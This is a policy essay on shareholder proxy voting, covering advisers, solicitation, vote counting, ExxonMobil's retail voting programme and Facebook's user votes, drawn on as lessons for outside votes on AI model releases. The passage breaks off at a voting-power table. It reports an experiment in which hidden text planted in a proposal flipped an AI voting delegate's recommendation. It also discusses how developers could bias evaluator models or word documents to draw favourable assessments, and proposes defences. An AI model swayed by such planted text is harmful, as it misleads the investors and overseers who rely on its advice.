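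But advisers may profit from false alarms. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2026) analyses an adviser who gives recommendations to the whole market but sells the detailed research only to subscribers. The adviser gains by slanting the public recommendation against the more likely result, because shareholders will pay more for the research when a close vote is more likely. The adviser still has good reason to keep the research itself accurate. An AI evaluator who sold private briefings would have the same incentive to exaggerate public warnings. Paying evaluators a fixed fee for each assessment, whatever they conclude, would remove that incentive.

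### The dispute over advisers in 2025 and 2026

Companies have long complained that proxy advisers make mistakes and apply the same rules to every business. Republican politicians have also accused the advisers of pushing social and environmental causes. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized advice" from ISS and Glass Lewis.

The order told the SEC to enforce its anti-fraud rules against proxy advisers and to consider requiring them to register as investment advisers and disclose more about their conflicts of interest. An appeals court had ruled in July that the SEC could not regulate their advice under the law on proxy solicitation, so the agency needed other legal grounds. The order also told the Labor Department to tighten the duties of pension plans that use proxy advisers. Finally, it told the SEC to consider revising or rescinding rules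 on shareholder proposals, and in September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the main one in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

The order tells the SEC to examine whether investors who use the same adviser are coordinating their votes, which could affect the advisers' clients more than the advisers. In *Executive Order Targeting ISS and Glass Lewis*, the corporate lawyers Barshay, Lu and Mi warn that the SEC might then treat investors as a group if they automatically follow the same recommendations. Eight funds that each own 1 per cent of a company would together exceed the 5 per cent threshold for a detailed public filing. The lawyers welcome the order's demands for transparency and accountability, and expect it to speed up a move to custom voting policies, which would make votes harder to predict.

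Competition authorities have also taken an interest. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly opened an investigation of both firms in November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had told ISS that the firm's business raised no antitrust concerns, as Godoy (2026) reported in *DOJ to raise antitrust concerns over investor advice duopoly*.

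The 1987 letter assumed that ISS would not advise on "corporate operations or business activities", and the department objected that ISS now sells consulting to companies. It also noted that the two firms control more than 90 per cent of the industry. But in withdrawing the letter, the department did not accuse ISS of breaking the law, and it emphasised that following a recommendation does not by itself harm competition.

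States have tried to regulate the advice directly. A Texas law requires advisers to give a financial justification and make public disclosures when a recommendation takes account of sustainability. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and a federal court stopped the state from enforcing the law against them. In June 2026 another federal judge blocked a Kansas law on recommendations that oppose management, on the ground of viewpoint discrimination (Law360, *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*). The attorneys general of Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have also sued ISS under competition or consumer protection laws, and no court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

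The SEC has also gone to court to make ISS comply with a subpoena in an investigation of the firm's influence over institutional voters. In *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026), ISS STOXX argues that the agency's demand for millions of lines of data on clients' votes violates the First Amendment and could expose ISS and its clients to retaliation. Mattera (2026), in *Regulators and the Anti-DEI Witch Hunt*, thinks the fear is justified and sees the investigation as part of a campaign against the president's perceived enemies. The federal judge hearing the case in Pennsylvania has appeared reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

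Whatever one thinks of diversity policies, it is reasonable to worry about two firms having this much influence, and about the conflict of interest created by consulting. But a government that punishes advisers for their opinions would also make them less useful, because clients could no longer tell whether a recommendation reflected research or fear of punishment. AI evaluators could face the same pressure if a government wanted a popular model released or a disfavoured developer blocked. Rules for evaluators should therefore cover their funding, conflicts of interest and methods, but not their conclusions.

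Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its benchmark policy in 2027 and to base its recommendations on each client's own priorities. It has also said it will register with the SEC as an investment adviser, as ISS already has. Separate policies should make clients less likely to vote as a bloc, but an adviser that misreads a pay plan will still pass the mistake on to every client whose policy depends on the misread detail.

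### AI systems that advise and vote

Some investors now want AI to replace the advisers. JPMorgan has reportedly built an internal system called Proxy IQ to help vote $7 trillion of clients' assets. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, an essay by a political scientist on the Free Systems site, notes that the bank had given few details of how the system would work. The essay describes two attempts to build something similar.

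The political scientist first worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write down a personal philosophy of corporate governance, which included a liking for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. When given a real shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, the resulting delegate recommended a vote against, for reasons the political scientist agreed with. The political scientist then added text to the proposal that the model could read but a person could not see, falsely claiming that large investors and both proxy advisers supported it. The delegate switched to recommending a vote in favour.

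The second system was meant to imitate ISS. It used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions based on ISS's principles, and its recommendations matched those of ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real shareholder proposals. But small changes in the instructions, such as emphasising long-term shareholder value or accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed how often the two agreed. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has much of the influence that ISS's policy team has now.

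This system was harder to manipulate, but not immune. It had opposed a proposal for Disney to report on its diversity programmes, but changed its recommendation after the author added a visible section that called the subject a priority for institutional investors. One person's experiment with a few attacks is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, and newer models may resist them better. But it does show that an AI adviser can appear to share its user's values when it reads normal documents and still fail when someone writes a document to influence it.

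*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every fund investor a personal AI representative. Investors would answer questions about their views and perhaps give a long interview. A language model would then estimate how likely each investor is to support a given proposal, and the fund would average these probabilities, weighted by each investor's holding.

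Suppose three investors own 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 40, 90 and 60 per cent. The weighted average is 59 per cent, so the fund could cast 59 per cent of its votes in favour, or all of them. If the model first rounded each estimate to a yes or a no, support would be 50 per cent. The result can therefore depend on a rounding rule that few of the investors would ever hear about.

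People could have detailed preferences represented without reading hundreds of proposals. Fulay and colleagues also hope that the models could eventually predict how people would vote if they had time to study the question. These predictions would be valuable for AI safety, where few voters have that time, but very difficult to check. If a representative votes differently from its owner, the difference may come from better reasoning or from an error about the owner's views. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that such systems may predict some groups less accurately than others and may lead people to stop paying attention. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the whole system.

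Goodwin would give AI a smaller role. Tumelo's system retrieves passages from company filings, answers questions only from those passages and cites them. Tumelo measured its accuracy at 99.2 per cent, compared with around 84 per cent for general-purpose models on proxy statements, though these are the vendor's own benchmarks. If a decision depended on 100 separate facts and the errors were independent, a system with 99.2 per cent accuracy would get all of them right only 45 per cent of the time.

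Goodwin thinks AI can apply a measurable rule, such as opposing pay rises above a fixed limit, but should not decide whether an issue is important to a company, because different models give different answers. An overseer of AI developers could similarly use a model to check whether a developer ran every test its policy requires, and have people judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### If overseers share the same evaluators

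An outside council would probably depend on a few organisations with the skill and access to test advanced models. Like proxy advice, a test costs about the same to produce however many people use it. A developer may also prefer to share its most sensitive models with only one or two testers it knows. Delegates who appear to judge a release independently may therefore all be repeating one evaluator's opinion.

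Hiring more evaluators would help less than it seems if they all analysed their results with the same AI model. They would tend to repeat the model's mistakes, like voters who all rely on one misleading summary.

The problem is worse if the developer under review made the shared model. The developer could train it to favor the developer's own products. Even without any intended bias, a model trained on similar data and by similar methods might miss the same dangers as the one it is assessing. Using a competitor's model would create the opposite conflict of interest, since the competitor gains if a release is delayed. Developers also write the documents that an AI adviser would read, so they could learn which phrases tend to produce a favorable assessment, much as the added section did with the imitation of ISS.

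The council should therefore use models from at least two developers and have people investigate whenever the models disagree. One could be an open model that the council runs on its own computers, so that no company can change it without the council's knowledge. Before each decision, staff could remove hidden text and rewrite the developer's summary in neutral language to see whether the advice changes. Evaluators should disclose which models they use and should not sell consulting to developers they assess. At least one evaluator should test the released system directly and reach a conclusion before seeing the others' findings.

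## Soliciting and counting votes, and where both fail

Good voting advice is useful only if voters return their ballots and someone counts them correctly. At a public company, the board has most of the control over this process. It sets the date of the vote, writes the company's proxy statement, pays its solicitor from company funds and can often see how the vote is going before it ends.

### How a solicitation runs

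A company starts with a broker search, asking banks and brokers how many of their clients need voting materials. It usually must do this at least 20 business days before the record date. In January 2026, SEC staff said they would accept a later search if the company reasonably believed its materials would still arrive in time, according to National Law Review's *SEC Updates Proxy Rules and Schedules C&DIs* (2026).

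Next, the company files its proxy statement with the SEC. For a routine ballot, it can file the final version on the day it goes out. In a contested election, it must file a draft at least ten days before sending the final version, which gives SEC staff time to comment.

Some shareholders then receive a full package with a proxy card or voting instruction form, while others get only a notice with a web address, at least 40 days before the meeting. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes to Make E-Delivery the Default Option* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let investment funds deliver documents electronically unless an investor objects. Investors currently have to opt in.

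Companies can get a list of the beneficial owners who have not objected to being identified. The solicitor next telephones those on the list who own the most shares and have not voted. It must go through brokers to reach the owners who objected.

Shareholders can change their minds until the vote closes, because a later proxy cancels an earlier one. In a contest, both sides therefore keep sending proxy cards to people who have already voted. A board that expects to lose may also postpone the meeting, as Dell's did. Dell's merger agreement had treated every unvoted share as a vote against the buyout, but when the buyers raised their price, the board's committee agreed to count only voted shares.

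Finally, a tabulator adds up the votes and the inspector certifies the result. In a close contest, representatives of both sides go through the proxies and challenge any that are unsigned, wrongly dated or signed by someone without authority.

### Who pays for the campaign

The company pays for the board's campaign. Challengers pay for their own and usually recover the money only if they win, because the new board can then agree to repay them. In *Rosenfeld v. Fairchild* (1955), New York's highest court allowed both kinds of payment in a dispute over company policy. Fairchild, an aircraft company, had paid about $134,000 in campaign expenses for the directors who lost and, with shareholders' approval, $127,000 for the challengers who replaced them.

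The sums are now much larger. In 2021 the small fund Engine No. 1 ran four candidates for ExxonMobil's board. ExxonMobil disclosed that it planned to spend $35 million more than usual on the election, and some experts thought it spent over $100 million. Reports of Engine No. 1's spending range from $12.5 million to $30 million. These figures appear in Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System's *Verified Shareholder Complaint for Violation of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), from a later lawsuit against the company.

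Engine No. 1 won three seats despite being outspent, with the votes of ExxonMobil's three largest investors. Challengers may find such support harder to get. In October 2026 the SEC published a report on that campaign and warned that institutions that act together to influence a company could face more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

Until 2022, shareholders who voted by proxy also had to choose between the two sides' cards. A shareholder who wanted most of the board's candidates and one of the challenger's often had to attend the meeting to vote that way. The SEC now requires each side to use a **universal proxy card**, which lists all the candidates. Challengers must still solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power, so the reform left most of their expense in place.

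### Procter & Gamble against Trian

The 2017 contest at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company, took place under the old rules. Trian, an investment fund, owned about $3.5 billion of P&G's stock, roughly 1.5 per cent of the company. It wanted a board seat for its co-founder Nelson Peltz, who thought P&G was slow and bureaucratic, but the board refused.

P&G expected to spend $35 million on the contest and Trian $25 million. Trian could recover its costs if the campaign raised the value of its shares by 0.7 per cent. Someone with $1 million of stock could not have justified the same campaign. As a shareholder, Trian also bore about $500,000 of what P&G spent to defeat it.

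Individuals owned around 40 per cent of P&G, so both sides repeatedly sent them letters and proxy cards. Trian's card offered Peltz and ten of the board's eleven candidates, leaving out Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico. A shareholder who wanted Peltz to replace a different director could not vote that way by proxy, though a universal proxy card would have allowed it.

The meeting took place on 10 October. The result then changed twice.

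| Date in 2017 | Basis of the count | Ahead | Margin in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | P&G's estimate from its solicitors | P&G's candidate | About 6.15 million |
| 15 November | The inspector's preliminary count | Peltz | 42,780 |
| December | The inspector's count after both sides' challenges | P&G's candidate | About 498,000 |

The two sides had planned to spend $60 million on the contest, and the final margin was about 0.02 per cent of P&G's shares. The inspector was IVS Associates, which had also counted the Dell vote. By the time its last count came out, P&G's board had decided to add a seat for Peltz anyway, starting in March 2018.

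P&G's first estimate was wrong by more than ten times the final margin. Errors of this size rarely matter, because most corporate votes are not close. ExxonMobil's *2026 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2026) reported that about 88.1 per cent of the company's shares were represented in May 2026, and the final count was 87.8 per cent. The difference of about 12 million shares did not matter, because directors were winning with 98 per cent.

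### Most small shareholders do not vote

*Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2022) examined anonymous voting records covering nearly all US shareholders. Individual investors voted about 32 per cent of their shares on average, and those with more at stake voted more often. Those who voted gave less support to the managers of companies that had performed badly, so low turnout also leaves out some people who would have held managers to account.

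ExxonMobil has an unusually large number of small shareholders. Individuals held nearly 40 per cent of its shares in 2025 but voted only a quarter of them, according to Davis Polk's *New ExxonMobil program for retail shareholders aims to promote greater participation* (2025). Individuals who did not vote therefore held nearly 30 per cent of the company.

A high official turnout can hide how many owners did not vote. The 87.8 per cent turnout at ExxonMobil's 2026 meeting includes about 480 million shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. Stock exchange rules let brokers vote such shares on routine matters, which here meant approving the auditor, and those votes help the company reach a quorum. On every other question the same shares are **broker non-votes**, present but not voted. The figures in ExxonMobil's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) imply that the owners of only about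 76 per cent of the shares took part in electing directors. A large gap between the votes on the auditor and the votes on everything else therefore suggests that many owners did not vote.

### Facebook's votes and the 30 per cent rule

Facebook gave its users a vote between 2009 and 2012, which is probably the closest precedent for a technology company letting the public decide its policies. In February 2009, users protested new terms of service that seemed to give the company permanent rights over their material. Facebook withdrew the terms and promised that users could vote on future changes.

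Under the rules Facebook then adopted, a proposed change went to a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result was binding if more than 30 per cent of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

| Vote | Question | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Adopt the new governing documents? | 665,654 | 0.3% | 74% in favour | Adopted them |
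| June 2012 | Change the terms and privacy policy? | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against | Changed them |
| December 2012 | Abolish user voting, among other changes? | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% against | Abolished it |

Facebook had over a billion users by the last vote, so about 300 million people would have had to vote for the result to be binding. Facebook argued that letting the number of comments trigger a vote encouraged users to write many comments instead of good ones. That was a fair criticism of the trigger, since a campaign could get people to paste the same text thousands of times, but it was a weak reason to ignore the people who voted.

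Critics blamed the low turnout in June 2012 partly on poor publicity. Facebook emailed its users about the changes it proposed that November, and the number of votes nearly doubled. But turnout was still more than 400 times too low, so better publicity alone could not have saved the system.

Under the 30 per cent rule, not voting had the same effect as letting Facebook decide. The rule also gave the company a reason to keep turnout low, although there is no evidence that it deliberately did so. A listed company can meet its quorum because institutions vote large blocks of shares and brokers supply more. Facebook's users had one vote each and no way to delegate it. Even with delegation, privacy groups would have needed to sign up hundreds of millions of people.

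### ExxonMobil's standing instructions

ExxonMobil responded to low turnout by letting individual shareholders vote automatically. A shareholder who joins its Retail Voting Program gives a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every future meeting. GableGotwals' *ExxonMobil Breaks New Ground with Retail Voting Program Authorized by SEC* explains that the instruction can cover all matters, or all except contested elections and major transactions such as mergers.

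SEC rules normally limit a proxy to one meeting, but in September 2025 the agency's staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against Exxon Mobil's retail voting programme. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) describes several safeguards the staff relied on. The company must remind participants every year that they are enrolled, and participants can leave the programme or vote differently at a particular meeting.

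The idea predates the programme; Skadden notes that the SEC asked for comments on advance voting instructions in 2010. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025), supporters of the idea point out that low turnout among individual shareholders gives institutions and activist funds more influence. Proskauer's *Corp Fin Allows Auto Voting for Retail Shareholders* adds that companies with many small shareholders have struggled to pass some proposals since brokers lost much of their freedom to vote without instructions.

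But the programme only lets participants give a standing instruction to vote with the board, not to oppose it or follow an independent policy. When Vanguard offered its fund investors several voting policies in 2026, those who chose to follow the board held only 38 per cent of the participating assets. Vanguard's investors are different people with different holdings, but their choices make it hard to believe that nearly everyone who wants to vote automatically wants to vote with the board.

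By 1 March 2026 more than 100,000 shareholders with over 3 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares had joined its voting programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). New York City's comptroller, acting for the city's police pension fund, submitted a proposal asking for more options in the programme. The board opposed the proposal, so participants automatically voted against it unless they overrode their instruction.

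Votes cast through the programme did not decide the result. The proposal got 23.5 per cent of all votes cast. If holders of 3 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares voted against it through the programme, leaving out their votes would raise support only to 24.6 per cent.

A larger programme could decide a close election. Suppose shareholders vote 60 of every 100 shares and a challenger wins by 33 to 27. If individuals who had not been voting then enrolled another 15 shares (equivalent to half of the unvoted retail shares at ExxonMobil in 2025), the board would win by 42 to 33, even though no shareholder had changed their mind about the candidates.

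Two pension funds have sued. City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) accuses the directors of breaching their duties and breaking federal law. The Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System calls the programme a perpetual proxy and objects that participants are voting for directors whose names nobody yet knows. It also argues that the right to opt out is illusory, because someone who never bothered to vote is unlikely to study each ballot to override an instruction. Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* similarly predicts that many participants will stop following the company's meetings.

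ExxonMobil answered such concerns by stressing that joining is voluntary and free. Its lawyers at Davis Polk, who helped design the programme, see it as another option for investors who would otherwise not vote. That defence would be stronger if the programme offered other voting policies.

The lawsuits moved too slowly to affect the 2026 meeting. In February the Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System (2026) accused ExxonMobil of trying to delay a ruling until after the vote. A New Jersey judge later transferred a police pension fund's proposed class action to Texas, according to Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*. An AI oversight scheme would need a faster way to settle disputes, because a ruling after the vote may come too late to prevent a release.

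### Why management wins the close votes

If neither side could predict or influence the result of a close vote, managers would lose by one percentage point about as often as they won by one. In *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (2008), Yale law professor Yair Listokin tested this on proposals that managers had put to shareholders and found far more narrow wins than narrow defeats for managers. He concluded that managers learn during the vote how it is likely to end and use that knowledge to change the result.

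A company that is slightly behind can lawfully have its proxy solicitor call friendly shareholders who have not voted, postpone the meeting until enough of them have, or withdraw a proposal that is about to fail. Listokin's result doesn't show which of these happened in any particular case, and a single narrow win is no evidence of manipulation. A pattern of narrow wins over many votes is the sign of the company's advantage, especially if it often postponed its meetings.

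Challengers usually know less than management about how a vote is going. In 2013 several investors asked shareholders of the bank JPMorgan to stop Jamie Dimon from serving as both chairman and chief executive. Shortly before the meeting, Broadridge stopped giving the investors running vote totals, while the bank continued to receive them.

Managers also win most close votes on proposals they oppose. *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) found that shareholder proposals narrowly fail much more often than they narrowly pass. This weakens studies that measure the effects of shareholder proposals by comparing those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. If managers can push some proposals below 50 per cent, the companies in the two groups may differ systematically.

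The SEC has proposed a change to Rule 14a-4 that could increase managers' advantage by letting them use more of the proxies they collect. Sometimes a shareholder plans to raise a proposal at the meeting, but the company leaves it off its own card. If the company knew about the proposal in time, it can currently vote its collected proxies on it only if the shareholder does not solicit a required percentage of shares. The change would let the company vote them even if the shareholder did.

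WilmerHale lists three conditions. The proxy statement must briefly describe the proposal and how the company intends to vote. The card must refer to that description. The card must have a box that shareholders can tick to stop the company from voting their shares on proposals left off the card. One box is enough for all such proposals, so a shareholder who supports the company on one and opposes it on another cannot show this on the card.

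The result of a vote can depend on whether a blank box on the company's card gives the company authority to vote on a proposal the card omits. Suppose only votes for and against count. Shareholders with 30 votes return the challenger's card in favour of a proposal, and shareholders with 60 votes return the company's card, which omits it. If ticking the box withholds authority, and shareholders with six of those 60 votes tick it, the company casts the other 54 against the proposal and defeats it. If ticking the box gives authority, and shareholders with six votes tick it, the company can cast only those six and the proposal passes.

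The SEC considered both reversing the default in this way and providing a separate box for each proposal, but chose neither. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, defends the change because shareholders cannot currently opt out when a company does have this authority. He argues that the proposal would give companies more flexibility and shareholders more control. The SEC also wants to relieve pressure on companies to print proposals that no rule requires them to include. Such proposals could become more common if it abolishes Rule 14a-8.

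Many people who return a company's card probably trust its board, but some will not read the description and so will vote on a question they never saw. A separate box for each proposal would be easy to print, and a ballot that listed the proposals themselves would be even better.

### Misleading appeals

SEC Rule 14a-9 forbids anyone soliciting proxies to make a false or misleading statement about an important fact, or to leave out a fact if the omission makes the rest misleading. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1964, shareholders themselves have been able to sue over misleading proxy materials.

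The protection has a gap that matters for outside overseers. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a company that owned 85 per cent of a bank wanted to buy out the other shareholders at $42 a share. The bank's directors called the price high and urged those shareholders to approve the deal, but a jury found the shares were worth $18 more. The Supreme Court agreed that directors can break the law by giving reasons they do not believe. But it rejected the shareholders' federal claim because the majority owner could have approved the deal without their votes, so the misleading statement had not caused the loss.

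An AI developer that held an advisory vote could make the same defence. It could tell outside voters that a model was safe, win their approval, and later argue that it could have released the model anyway. The federal rules might not apply, because they cover votes attached to registered securities, and a council elected by the public would probably have no such securities. The charter would therefore need its own ban on misleading statements, with a penalty that does not depend on proving that the votes were decisive. For example, approval could lapse if a referee found that the developer had misled the voters.

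Misleading appeals are also the hardest failure to detect, because the people who were misled don't know it. One sign is a late correction to the proxy statement. Another is a public summary that contradicts the company's internal documents, though those documents usually emerge only in a lawsuit.

Challengers can mislead too. People who urge shareholders to vote a certain way but don't collect proxies are exempt from many solicitation rules, though an investor with more than $5 million of the company's stock must file any written appeal with the SEC. Smaller investors began filing such notices voluntarily, which put their campaigns on the agency's website for free. In January 2026 SEC staff said they would object to voluntary notices, and WilmerHale attributes this to abuses of the system.

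The SEC's September proposal on solicitation, release 33-11439, would abolish the notices for everyone. It would also shorten the broker search, end the separate delivery of annual reports, and remove a 20-business-day delivery deadline that applies when a proxy statement refers readers to other filings (SEC 2026; WilmerHale). A faster search would help shareholders as well as companies. Abolishing the notices would stop small investors from misusing them, but it would also make it harder to learn what the largest investors were telling others. Limiting the length of notices and who may file them would have dealt with the abuse while keeping more of that information public.

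### Lost, doubled and uncast votes

In August 2008 Yahoo announced that its chief executive, Jerry Yang, had won re-election to the board with about 85 per cent of the vote. A large investor that had opposed Yang doubted the total and asked for a check. Broadridge, which had passed on the votes, found that it had cut off part of some large numbers. Yang had still won, but with about 66 per cent, and opposition was more than twice as high as Yahoo first reported.

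Over-voting happens when a broker submits more votes than it has shares. Kahan and Rock trace this to the way brokers pool their clients' shares. Suppose a broker holds 1,000 shares for ten clients and lends 200 of them to another investor. The votes go with the lent shares, so the broker has only 800 votes left. But it may not have decided which clients have lost their votes, and all ten may receive ballots. If all ten vote, the broker receives instructions for 1,000 votes when it has only 800, and the new owner of the other 200 shares can vote as well.

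Low turnout usually hides the problem. If the clients return instructions for only 300 shares, the broker has more than enough votes. Over-voting is therefore most likely to appear in hard-fought contests, when turnout is high and a few votes may decide the result. In 2005 a trade association of the firms that keep companies' share registers reviewed 341 shareholder votes and found signs of over-voting in all of them. Brokers normally correct their totals before the final count, so the results were not necessarily wrong. But to correct a total, someone has to choose which clients' instructions to reduce, and those clients may never learn that their votes did not count.

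Votes can also disappear or change without anyone noticing. For example, a replaced database entry turned T. Rowe Price's vote against the Dell buyout into a vote for it. Over-voting shows up when a broker's vote total exceeds its holdings, but a lost or altered vote usually shows up only if the voter can check how the system recorded it.

### What would be worse at an AI developer

An AI developer would have several of these advantages over outside voters at once. In a shareholder vote, the board controls the meeting date and much of the money for soliciting votes, but the company's accounts are audited, analysts study its business, and shareholders can get a copy of the voter list or have the company forward their letters. Voters on an AI safety policy would know much less. The developer might hold the only full set of test results. If the voters were its users, it might also hold their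 names and contact details.

**Misleading appeals** would probably worsen the most. At a listed company, a challenger can read the proxy statement and reply to it in public. An AI developer could campaign by having its assistant explain the ballot to each user privately. Millions of people might hear slightly different arguments, and nobody outside the company could answer them all. During a vote, the assistant should give users a neutral text approved by an independent official, with a link to each side's case. Regulators have not tested such a rule on AI assistants, so outside investigators would need to sample the assistant's answers and publish what they find.

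Letting a developer control the timetable would strengthen the incumbent's advantage that Listokin measured. The developer could schedule a vote on a weaker safeguard for the week after it released a popular product, or postpone the vote when early returns looked bad. The charter should fix election dates, and only the referee should be able to postpone a vote. Neither side should see running totals, although officials could publish turnout so that both sides know where to send reminders. Sealing the totals would deny managers the information they seem to use in close votes, but there is little evidence from companies of how well this works.

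If the developer kept the voter list, it could decide which accounts counted as active or fake, and use what it knew about users to choose which ones to remind to vote. An independent registrar should hold the list and forward messages from both sides on equal terms. US proxy rules have long required companies either to share their list with a challenger or to send out the challenger's materials at the challenger's expense.

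Counting could be easier than it is at a listed company. Outside voters would not hold their votes through brokers or lend them, so over-voting would mostly disappear. The main danger would be one person registering many times, which AI makes easier. The registrar would have to check identities, and would then hold a list of names and votes that needs protection from the developer and from governments.

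The best-supported remedies concern how votes are counted. At P&G, the company's own estimate was off by millions of votes, and an independent inspector and a right to challenge ballots settled the contest. At Yahoo, a voter that knew how it had voted exposed an error that the official process had missed. Receipts would let all voters check their own ballots, provided that they could not use the receipts to prove their vote to someone offering a bribe. A universal ballot that lists every candidate is also inexpensive, and because of it voters no longer have to choose between two cards.

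Unequal spending is harder to fix. Repaying challengers only when they win discourages candidates with good arguments and little money. The levy that pays for the council could also fund an equal, small budget for each qualified candidate, and the charter could limit what the developer spends. That limit would need to cover spending by friendly groups that the developer funds.

No known remedy gets most of the public to vote. Turnout stayed below a tenth of one per cent even with Facebook's email, and ExxonMobil's programme signed up about 3 per cent of its shares by casting all their votes the same way. A policy vote should therefore not depend on a turnout that the scheme is unlikely to reach. The registrar could instead invite a random sample of a few thousand people, pay them for their time and give them both sides' evidence before they vote. Some would decline, and the registrar would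 have to replace them with similar people. But a developer would find it much harder to dismiss the result by saying that only its critics had voted.

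## A worked scheme for outside votes on releasing a model

Several writers have proposed giving outsiders or staff a formal say in an AI developer's decisions. Their proposals differ mainly in who would take part and whether the developer could ignore the result.

### Proposals for a say in AI companies

AI developers have mostly just asked people for their opinions. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft principles for AI, and how Meta, Microsoft and other companies joined a Stanford forum to hear what users want from AI agents. Cohen and Suzor observe that the company running such an exercise usually picks the questions and judges which recommendations are feasible. It can therefore keep anything that threatens its business off the agenda.

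The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* is more ambitious. It suggests a golden share, a stakeholder council, and evaluation juries of experts, who would score how severe a test result is when it is unclear whether the result is acceptable. It also favors giving staff more power, and cites the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021. But it warns that employees have money at stake and don't always have the information they need. It leaves open whether the stakeholder council's decisions would bind the developer.

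Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes giving staff a chamber with a veto over the company's main strategic decisions. Investors would have the other chamber. The two would choose the top managers together, but people outside the company would still have no vote. Ferreras argues that AI changes too quickly for regulators to keep up, and that the people who build it learn much more than regulators do, much sooner. The proposal goes well beyond German law, under which employees of large companies elect half of the supervisory board but investors choose the chair, who breaks ties.

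In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving seven groups, including technical practitioners, elected representatives and affected communities, more power as the risk rises. Low-risk uses of AI would need only hearings and public comments, while high-risk uses would need joint decisions in which groups could have a veto. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that their plan has few means of forcing a powerful developer to comply and no clear method for finding people who can legitimately speak for a community.

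Another approach is to let people challenge decisions they had no part in making. Cohen and Suzor think this requires groups that can organise, several bodies that check one another, and information that doesn't come only from the company. Most existing complaint procedures are for individuals. Lawfare has published a proposal for a court-like system in which users could flag responses they believe break a model's fundamental rules. That could correct bad answers, but it would come too late to stop a dangerous release.

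*AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant, proposes giving a body outside management its own class of shares, with the power to halt a release once the model crosses a defined risk threshold. Variant argues that if the body only had a right to be consulted, the board could listen and then go ahead anyway. It also expects investors to accept a veto over a short list of actions more readily than an open-ended one.

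None of these proposals lets people delegate votes on a safety decision, and no leading AI developer appears to do so. The nearest match is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that the largest AI companies would give half of their stock to a public fund, and that a seven-member commission would vote those shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* adds that the commission would also name the fund's representatives on each company's board.

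This would be delegation on a national scale, but no citizen could choose, instruct or recall a delegate. Half of a company's stock may also carry less than half of its votes. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders, for example, never have more than 49.9 per cent of the votes in total. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* opposes even minority government stakes, arguing that state ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism.

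Chainscore Labs' *How to Architect a Delegated Voting System for AI Governance* describes delegated votes on matters such as a model's ethical guardrails. But it is a vendor's guide for blockchain-based AI projects, where token holders vote, not a plan for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

### One share and five groups

The following scheme is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer's charter creates one special share, which a nonprofit council holds. The share pays no dividends, and its only power is to block the release of any model that a named testing institute places above a stated risk threshold. The threshold might be the 5 per cent limit on novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task. The developer can release models below the threshold without a vote.

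Five groups direct the share. Each sends the council one member, who casts all of the group's votes, and a deputy, who steps in when the member is absent. It takes 51 votes to block a release.

| Group | Who chooses its member | Votes | Combinations in which it is decisive | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Accredited testing organisations | 30 | 8 | 29% |
| Staff | Employees below senior management | 20 | 6 | 21% |
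| Public panel | 200 people picked at random | 20 | 6 | 21% |
| Customers | Organisations that represent users | 15 | 4 | 14% |
| Investors | Shareholders other than the founders | 15 | 4 | 14% |

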